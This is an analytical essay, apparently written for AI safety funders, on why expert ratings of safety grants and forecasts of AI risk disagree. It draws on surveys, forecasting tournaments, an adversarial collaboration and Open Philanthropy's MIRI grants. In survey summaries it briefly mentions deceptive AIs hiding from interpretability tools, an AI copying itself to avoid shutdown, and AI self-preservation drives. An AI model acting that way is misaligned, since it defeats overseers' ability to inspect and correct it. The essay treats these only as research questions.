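He found two sets of linked beliefs. In the first, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who held the first set of beliefs tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner.

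Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, but his diagram links statements rather than people. Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into separate groups. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, but the population doesn't split into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one, because most people are somewhere in between. The same could be true of Field's respondents. He could check by giving each respondent a combined score from "tool" to "agent" and seeing whether the distribution of scores has one peak or two.

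The published figures don't settle whether respondents fall into distinct groups. The standard deviations for the nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32, compared with 1.41 if respondents had spread evenly over the five answers. That rules out two equal groups that strongly agree and strongly disagree, but not milder groups, one mostly answering 2 and the other mostly answering 4. The links between statements could also be fairly loose, since Field drew one for any statistically significant correlation of at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

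At least 19% of respondents held two opinions that might seem opposed, since 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These opinions may be consistent, because someone could worry about catastrophes caused by less advanced AI. But a funder who sorted people by only one of these questions would put these respondents in different camps depending on which question it used.

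A bigger problem for AI safety funders is that only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work. The group's averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from seven people. They mostly agreed with each other. They averaged 1.29 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.93. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.57 and 3.27.

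Field's scale seems to separate safety researchers from other experts much better than it separates safety researchers from each other. Yudkowsky and Christiano would probably both reject the idea that we can always turn AIs off, but would still disagree about which safety research is worth funding. If a funder's panel consisted entirely of safety researchers, they might all be at the "agent" end of the scale, and the funder would need different questions to explain their ratings.

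Field also had respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rate the same statements again. The average answers barely changed, which he takes as evidence that respondents' worldviews are robust. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions. He could check how consistent each person was by comparing their two sets of answers, though this would probably overstate consistency over longer periods, because respondents could remember what they had said a few minutes earlier.

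He suggests that people may doubt AI risk because they don't know the safety literature. Among those familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The difference might equally be because people who already worry about AI read more about its risks.

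### Whether ratings come in bundles

Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* is the survey most like a funder's own task. He asked readers of his blog who had experience in alignment, especially in making grants, to value goods such as a journalist covering AI, a think tank and $1 million for a good grantmaker. The unit of value was one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. Alexander received 61 responses and kept 50. Most of the people he excluded had failed a question that checked whether they understood the task.

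One reader analysed the answers and found that they fell into three groups: support for policy work and think tanks, support for outreach, and support for technical work. For example, a respondent who put an unusually high value on one policy item tended to do the same for other policy items. The reader found broadly the same pattern with several methods, but warned against relying on the details.

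This is the best survey evidence that ratings in AI safety contain more than random error. If every answer had its own independent error, the answers wouldn't form bundles. The unusual unit of measurement can't easily explain the bundles either. Someone who thinks little of the typical technical researcher will give higher values to everything else, as a generous rater would, and this would tend to raise all three bundles together.

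Linked beliefs about the world could produce these bundles. A respondent who thinks governments can be persuaded to act has a reason to value think tanks, policy staff and direct improvements in policy. But respondents may also have tried to look consistent within one sitting. Someone who gave a high value to a policy researcher might feel obliged to do the same for a think tank that employs several of them.

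Professional loyalty could also explain this, if people who work in policy value policy more. Alexander separated respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience and found that the answers didn't change enough to be interesting. That is some evidence against the loyalty explanation, but with only 50 respondents, he could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Alexander published the raw data without names, and they would support a stronger test than O'Brien's. Everyone answered the same questions, except for two that he added partway through. Some goods are worth many times more than others, so an analyst could take logarithms of the values and then run the shuffle test for camps. A clear result would show that groups of people share patterns of preference, which the reader's bundles only suggest.

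Such a test still wouldn't explain the patterns. Alexander reports comparing respondents by experience, but not by how hard they think alignment is or how soon they expect dangerous systems.

### Different readings of the same question

In the comments on Alexander's survey, readers argued about an item on improving US AI policy by five percentage points. The median respondent valued this about as much as 13 technical academics or 32.5 "good video explainers". One reader found this absurd, given the US government's power over AI companies. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that almost any clarification would change his answer dramatically.

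Alexander had given respondents a definition. He asked them to picture the range of possible US policies, from worst to best by their own standards, and imagine its centre moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th. After seeing this, the second reader said he would probably still choose the video explainers, because he didn't think outcomes at those two percentiles differed much.

The definition therefore let respondents debate how much better a slightly better policy would be, instead of what the term meant. If two respondents disagree about that, the disagreement may be a real crux. Other items remained vague. One reader wasn't sure whether a "technical AI academic" had to be a professor, or whether the item covered a year of work or a whole career. Another thought that among the technical researchers he would call exceptional, the best might have 10,000 times as much impact as the worst.

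An older survey gives an idea of how much a respondent's answer can depend on how they read the question. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The second question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger published the answers with respondents' comments.

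One respondent answered 50%, but said his answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading of the question. Another answered 56%, but would have said 38% if he had taken the wording literally. Many said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable. But answers to this question ranged at least from 2% to 96%, and different readings seem unlikely to account for all of that range. The probabilities are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since 2021.

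In 2017, Bensinger had also predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give a similar claim a probability above 10%. Of the 19 respondents from those organizations who did technical or strategy research, only 11 gave an answer above 10% to the first question, about too little technical safety research. He thought opinion might have changed since then, but that his prediction might also have been wrong. Kosoy's division into Prosers and Poets depends on similar impressions, so a funder who wants to know which camps exist should ask people directly rather than rely on a well-connected insider.

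### How the choice of panel affects the answer

*What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion to all sentient beings. The wording and the choice of panel both affected the results. Fourteen researchers privately answered 14 polls on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then put the same polls, plus one more, to the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they received 1,444 votes.

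The panel was most divided over whether additional work on s-risks, the risks that AI leads to suffering on an enormous scale, is more important than additional work on existential risks. Its answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about what random answers from fourteen people would give. Forum voters were most divided over the statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, with a standard deviation of 3.1.

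The two figures are nearly identical, but the disagreements behind them may be quite different. On neglect, CaML noticed that voters who agreed tended to compare the field's attention with the moral stakes, while those who disagreed compared it with the attention most people give to animals. Both groups could be right, since a voter might easily believe that AI safety researchers care about animals much more than the general public does and that they still care far too little.

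The split in the s-risk poll is more likely to reflect a real difference in outlook, and CaML suggests that the panelists' different research interests may explain it. Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, counted at least seven of the fourteen panelists who worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, or were unusually focused on them. He doubted that the share among core alignment researchers was close to half.

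The panel's average on this question was +1.2, and forum voters' average was −1.2. If the other seven panellists had averaged −1.2 like the voters, the first seven would have needed to average +3.6 to produce the panel's result. With only two panellists averaging +3.6 and the other twelve averaging −1.2, the panel's average would have been about −0.5, and CaML would have reported that its panel leaned the other way. CaML points out that forum voters were not a neutral sample either.

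CaML names its panellists and had each of them answer the same 14 polls, so it could check whether people with similar specialisms answered similarly. With so few polls, some of the apparent agreement would be luck. Neutral answers would also be hard to interpret, because respondents could choose the middle of the scale whether they held a moderate view or had no idea.

### Asking the same people for beliefs and ratings

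Another poll covered a belief that might explain the split over feature and circuit analysis. Among forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will manage to hide from interpretability tools. CaML's panel averaged only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought this would happen only if developers put strong pressure on the model in training or gave it a lot of control over its successor's training. Someone who expects AIs to hide from the tools has a good reason to rate feature and circuit analysis low. But O'Brien's respondents didn't answer this question and CaML's didn't rate research areas, so the connection is a guess.

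A survey of AI governance experts was better designed to test such connections. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) contacted 229 people for *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 of them said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. These goals were more specific than reducing AI risk but less specific than a particular project. The same respondents estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive, and described their overall plan for how humanity could get through safely.

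Rethink Priorities, the think tank that ran the survey, could use the individual answers to test whether people with similar beliefs favoured similar goals. With 53 goals, the correlation between two unrelated respondents would have a standard error of about 0.14, much smaller than for O'Brien's interpretability raters. Respondents' plans would be especially useful for this test, because two people can agree about the level of risk and still want governments to do opposite things.

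Since July 2023, anyone with the link has been able to open the folder of results, but MichaelA and MaxRa still expect readers to follow its policy on sharing the contents. Their public description covers the survey's design but not its findings. The survey took place in October and November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A member of the team later said in a discussion of Rethink Priorities' survey that events since then had changed the governance field in major ways.

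### Which explanation the surveys favour

Alexander's survey is the strongest evidence for a worldview explanation, because people who placed a high value on one good tended to place a high value on the others. Field's results also suggest that beliefs are linked, but mostly among people outside AI safety. CaML's poll on s-risks is also consistent with a difference in worldview, although the panellists may disagree more about values than about facts.

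The evidence for ambiguity is more direct, because respondents described it themselves. Bensinger's respondents gave different numbers for different readings of one question, and CaML's voters apparently used different standards for what counts as neglected. Neither result shows that clearer questions would remove the rest of the disagreement. O'Brien's survey doesn't show whether the variance in its responses comes from camps, personal taste, random error or a mixture.

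These results make it reasonable to look for two schools of thought, but they don't give a funder grounds to divide its budget between them. Alexander's data are an easy place to start looking. If he also persuaded even twenty of his fifty respondents to value the same goods again, an analyst could estimate how stable each person's answers were.

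## What happens when experts discuss and rate again

Survey respondents usually don't hear each other's reasons, but a funder can let its raters argue about their scores and then rate again. Knowing how and why the scores changed should give the funder a better idea of what caused the disagreement.

### What discussion should change

Discussion should bring two raters' scores together if they disagree because one has missed a fact or misread the question. An hour of discussion probably won't settle a disagreement about whether prosaic methods will keep working, since researchers have argued about that for years.

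People with opposed worldviews can hear the same evidence, respond rationally and still disagree, because a worldview works much like a prior belief. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical priors must reach identical probabilities once their conclusions are common knowledge. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this theorem and calls its assumption of identical priors "problematic".

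Experts can end up further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, so each multiplies the odds by ten. The first forecast rises to about 1% and the second to about 77%, and the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

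The same can happen with ratings. In the earlier example of Organizations P and T, a rater who was 80% confident in prosaic methods valued P at only 1.6, because he thought it would probably get the money elsewhere. A rater who was 20% confident valued it at 2.8. If the first rater learns during the discussion that P won't get the other funding, his value for P rises to 8.2. The two raters are now 5.4 points apart instead of 1.2. They already disagreed about alignment before the discussion, but their scores for P didn't show it.

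Convergence is also hard to interpret, because people may agree after a discussion just to avoid being the only dissenter. In the NIH study described earlier, members of the same panel agreed much more after talking, but different panels still agreed with each other no better than chance.

A funder can check whether the raters persuaded each other or only split the difference by asking about the cruxes again. P's value was 1 + 9*p*, so a score of 5.5 implies that *p* is 50%. If both raters settle on 5.5 but still put *p* at 80% and 20%, and neither has changed his mind about the payoffs, they have split the difference.

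### Six researchers value the same grants twice

The closest real example with AI safety grants is a small exercise from 2022. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Nuño Sempere asked six people to value the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. He refers to nine grants but lists only eight, worth about $4.0 million together. His results include a ninth, scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, which is apparently the support for two AI researchers that Open Philanthropy puts at about $159,000.

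The participants estimated how much good each grant had done, relative to the others, beyond what would have happened without it. They worked in five steps:

1. They read a briefing on the grants that Sempere had written.
2. They compared pairs of grants in an app. A participant might say, with 90% confidence, that one grant was 1 to 10 times as valuable as another.
3. They compared grants within categories, such as abstract and prosaic alignment research, and then compared each category with one year of Paul Christiano's work.
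4. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
5. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and then made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among them.

Before the discussion, Sempere was surprised by how often one person's two estimates for the same grant didn't overlap at all, as if someone had first said 10 to 100 and then 500 to 1,000. His linked data compare the two estimates for five participants and nine grants, and the intervals didn't overlap in 19 of the 45 cases. One participant's intervals didn't overlap for six grants, and another's for only one.

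Well-calibrated intervals would fail to overlap much less often. A 90% interval should miss the true value 10% of the time, so at least one of a pair should miss it at most 20% of the time. If neither misses, both contain the true value and must overlap. We would therefore expect at most about nine failures in 45, less than half of what Sempere found. The participants were inconsistent, and they were also overconfident, because their intervals were too narrow to account for that inconsistency.

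This is direct evidence of noise within one person, which grant records and one-off surveys can't provide. It isn't a clean measure of occasion noise, because the two methods may have led people to different answers. People might think differently when they have to value all prosaic research before considering a particular grant than when they compare two grants directly. Sempere also doesn't remember making clear whether he wanted actual or expected values. Participants who gave expected values would have had reason to give narrower intervals, which overlap less often.

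*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports similar inconsistencies from an earlier exercise. Six researchers connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, compared the value of 15 pieces of research, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One researcher's chain of comparisons implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Another took particular care to be consistent, but his comparisons still implied that one piece was either 10 or 50,000 times as valuable as another, depending on which comparisons Sempere multiplied together.

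The researchers ranked the items fairly similarly but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. One researcher valued his top item at about 100,000 times his bottom one, while for another the ratio was about four trillion. A funder might reasonably use such estimates to draw up a shortlist but shouldn't divide money in proportion to them.

### What the discussion changed

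After the discussion of the 2018 grants, Sempere found the final estimates "fairly concordant". The six participants gave these intervals for the first grant in his results, which paid for research on AI governance at Oxford:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six intervals include the values from 48 to 54, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because an interval as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost any positive estimate. The person who gave 48 to 90 was confident that this grant accounted for at least about half the value of all nine grants, while the person who gave −16 to 54 thought it might have done harm.

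The results from before and after the discussion concern different kinds of overlap, so comparing them doesn't show that discussion turned disagreement into agreement. Before the discussion, one person's two estimates often failed to overlap, whereas the overlap Sempere reports afterwards is between different people's estimates. He also changed how he asked for the estimates and accidentally collected means before the discussion and medians after it. Even if the participants did move closer together, the new method or another month to think might explain it, because no comparison group made new estimates without talking.

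The participants also had a lot in common before they started. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted, and four of the six had taken part in his earlier exercise. They all read the same briefing, and some complained that it was partly subjective. One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes. He is the closest thing to a control for social pressure, but one person is too few to show much.

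Sempere considers the convergence only a "weak and positive signal of accuracy". He suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants, the test that the NIH panels failed.

He also proposes that people estimate each step by which a grant might do good. For example, he estimated how much the Centre for the Governance of AI had reduced existential risk. He got 0.081% using single numbers for each step and 0.52%, more than six times as much, using ranges. His single numbers seem to give 0.16%. He apparently got half that because he multiplied by the 50% starting chance of a good outcome as well as by the five-percentage-point improvement in it. I could find this likely error only because he wrote out the steps, and raters who share only their totals can correct much less of each other's work.

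### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to change the minds of people who disagreed much more. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants discussed their forecasts in four stages, and the institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning.

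The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few experts and superforecasters changed their minds after discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. They had argued in slow comment threads, where one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback. Another wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". About half of the experts dropped out. Many participants may never have had a proper discussion, so the tournament is only weak evidence that the disagreement could survive one.

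People who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear and biological catastrophe, which makes it harder to sort the forecasters into camps. They may share a belief that civilization is fragile, or they may just give high numbers to unlikely events, as some raters give high scores. How the institute asked the question could also matter a great deal. One reader pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of this effect had surprised the team, but that he expected it to be smaller among tournament participants.

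### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists familiar with the subject.

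Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator's help. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Before and after the project, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an almost total and permanent collapse of civilization.

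| Group | Time | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The skeptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group.

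Discussion probably caused little of this. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the study's definition of one. The sixth gave no reason.

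At the end, the lowest forecast in the concerned group was still above the highest among the skeptics. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how divided the field is. But its persistence suggests that the skeptics' beliefs were stable. The institute chose them partly for the low forecasts they had made in the 2022 tournament. If those forecasts had been mostly occasion noise, many of the skeptics would have given much higher numbers when asked again months later. However, people who know they were recruited as skeptics may also feel some pressure to remain skeptical.

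### Four explanations for the remaining gap

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why the groups disagreed. One was that the groups hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. The evidence was moderately against this, because each side could list most of the other's main points. For instance, concerned participants knew that skeptics thought killing everyone would be hard and considered the case for AI risk mostly theoretical. Still, some participants thought the other side had misunderstood them, and people can repeat an argument without fully grasping it.

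Another possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

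The 5% figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each was. It was bound to be small on the skeptics' side. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that if one question could be expected to close most of a gap, the two sides would already disagree less. So the figure doesn't show that either side was closed-minded.

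The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A long discussion of what worries one side could therefore leave the other's views unchanged. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views. A funder could use some of these questions to plan a discussion.

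There was stronger evidence that the groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The skeptics put the probability of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned put it at 40%.

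Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes counted. But the two groups still disagreed about this century when the definition was broader. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%.

Finally, the groups may have had different worldviews that went beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. This evidence comes mainly from participants' own explanations. The institute didn't test whether the skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments on other subjects.

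For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign that important evidence had appeared. They may also have wanted to agree with their friends. Either way, raters from one circle may change their scores together, so a funder shouldn't count each change as a separate piece of evidence.

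### Whether later events favoured one side

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more than experts. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

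A concerned rater could fairly say that this makes the skeptics' judgment about AI less credible. Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Some of those questions were about subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, and accuracy on them may be weak evidence of good judgment about AI. Still, four AI benchmarks are too few to establish which group's forecasts for 2100 to trust.

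Adversarial collaborations in science have had more mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on a survey and interviews of 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars who gave up partway weren't included, and they might have been less positive. The scientists could also usually run a study together and look at the result, whereas nobody in 2023 could run a study to find out what AI would do by 2100.

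### What a funder could try

Sempere's participants rated actual safety grants but came from one social circle. The institute brought together participants with opposed views, who made forecasts about catastrophes. Neither study had opposed camps rate the same organizations, so the studies can't show how much disagreement over ratings would remain after discussion.

A large gap in forecasts needn't lead to a large gap in ratings, either. One skeptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That skeptic might rate safety organizations much as a concerned participant would. Two concerned raters could also disagree about what to fund, as Yudkowsky and Christiano do.

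A funder could fill this gap by adding a discussion to the eight-rater study proposed earlier. The changes between that study's two rounds would show how much scores vary without discussion. The funder would then split the raters into two panels, each with two people from each camp, and collect a third set of private scores after the panels had talked. It would compare the changes in the third round with those in the second to separate the effect of discussion from ordinary inconsistency.

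If both panels moved towards the same scores, they probably learned the same facts. If each panel settled on different scores, conformity would be the more likely explanation. With only two panels, the funder should treat either result as tentative evidence.

Sempere suggests that participants make their estimates more consistent before they talk to each other, which would keep some noise out of the discussion. Raters should also write down why they changed each score. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for reasons, and without them the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% would have looked like a modest success for debate.

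## How AI safety funders have used divided advice

Funders have had to make grants while their advisers disagreed, and some have published how they decided. The most complete record is about MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

### What the reviewers of MIRI's work disagreed about

In 2016, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, whose research was mostly on agent foundations. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and consulted four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

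According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewers mainly assessed whether the work was new, correct and difficult. The advisers' most important question was whether the work dealt with a real obstacle to building safe AI. Because the two groups answered different questions, a reader can partly separate opinions of the work's quality from opinions of the agenda.

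Judgments of technical quality and of value to AI safety differed most clearly over a paper on formal systems that can check proofs about systems like themselves. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected future AI systems to rely on heuristics rather than prove theorems, and so thought the problem the paper tackled would probably never arise.

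Reviewers were more critical of the other published papers. One paper dealt with making predictions when feedback arrives late. An outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write up a correct argument. Neither was impressed by the paper, but their estimates of its difficulty differed by a factor of about ten. That gap looks more like ordinary rater noise than a difference in beliefs about the future of AI.

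Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential compared with other safety research. The advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

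Another adviser described something close to a crux in their disagreement with MIRI. MIRI seemed to be trying very hard to give an AI the right kind of model of the world, while the adviser preferred to assume that designers would get the model wrong and to make systems robust to that mistake. The adviser suspected that this difference accompanied several others and would lead to a different research agenda, but still thought somebody should explore MIRI's approach.

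In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded for MIRI. He agreed that two of the papers weren't particularly compelling on their own, and said that the interesting part was how they fitted together. He traced most of the difference in priorities to two questions: how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of transformative AI people build first. He thought basic research could change this more easily than the advisers believed.

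MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. They weren't, but by MIRI's own account this was weak evidence about whether it had made such progress. The advisers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Open Philanthropy chose them, and a panel with more theorists might have been divided.

### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

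Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, partly to signal accurately its view that MIRI had substantial value, but not enough to justify meeting all its funding needs.

Open Philanthropy also had reasons to fund MIRI's agenda despite doubting it. Few people were qualified to judge the work, so Open Philanthropy's own assessment could easily be wrong, and other funders were unlikely to step in. Open Philanthropy didn't share MIRI's unusual pessimism about standard approaches, but counted it partly in MIRI's favour because it thought the field would benefit from having some people who looked for ways those approaches could fail.

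In 2017, Dewey gave about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, taking other safety work into account. He would have given a lower figure based only on his own arguments, but he respected MIRI's researchers and thought it would be a mistake to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He wanted somebody to fund the research at roughly its existing scale, but was ambivalent about funding its growth.

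The grants grew quickly:

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy set the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | $0.50 million | Staff judgment after the reviews |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | $1.25 million | Staff judgment after one very positive new review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | $1.33 million | Committee members' combined judgments |
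| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | $3.85 million | Committee members' combined judgments |

Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI in 2017 largely because of one reviewer. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical, but it now had more reason to believe that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because it had by then made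 several other large grants in the field.

A funder that averaged its advisers' scores would hardly have changed its view. Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance of a very good outcome, and one well-qualified enthusiast can raise the estimate of that chance a lot. But a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find an enthusiast by luck. If one qualified reviewer in twenty would write a glowing review of any serious work, the chance of getting at least one from thirteen reviewers is about 49%. The enthusiasm here may also reflect the work itself, since logical induction was a newer result and Soares also thought it much more interesting than the papers that led to it.

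By 2020, Open Philanthropy's funding for MIRI had changed more than its stated reasons for giving it. In 2016, it had said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support two or three years later without a stronger case that the research was valuable. In announcing the 2020 grant, it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups. MIRI (2020) called the grant its largest to date. Together with the rest of the 2019 funding, it provided $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget.

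MIRI's later history can't settle who was right in 2016. AI has advanced a long way through deep learning, as the advisers supposed it might in their most confident criticism. Yudkowsky's doubts about solutions on paper don't show that the advisers were right, because he is no more hopeful about the alternatives.

### A committee that averaged budgets

The rule for setting grant sizes changed between 2017 and 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations well. After reading material from the grantees and meeting to discuss them, each member divided a set budget among them and could save some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations, rather than deciding by majority or consensus, to leave room for individual judgment.

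Suppose five members each propose a way to divide the same $10 million. If one of them gives an organization $5 million and the others give it nothing, averaging the five budgets gives it $1 million, while majority rule would give it nothing. Averaging has the same effect as giving each member $2 million to spend in the proportions they proposed.

An organization would also receive $1 million if all five members gave it that amount. The published grant would be the same either way, so a reader can't tell whether MIRI's $7.7 million came from broad agreement or from a few members who wanted it to have far more. Open Philanthropy published no individual votes with *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) or with the 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy says the same committee also set the size of two grants totalling $7.5 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

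The committee ended in February 2022, when two specialist teams took over its work. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, a team leader there said that staff often disagreed about which AI grants to recommend and had never settled those disagreements by majority vote.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individual advisers more influence. Its system is called the S-process, where "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, Tallinn was the only funder, and the process worked roughly as follows:

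1. The Recommenders drew their marginal utility curves and adjusted them after discussion.
2. Tallinn drew similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much he valued letting each of them direct another dollar.
3. An app used both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and produced recommended amounts.
4. Tallinn made final adjustments. He could also make grants that the process hadn't recommended.

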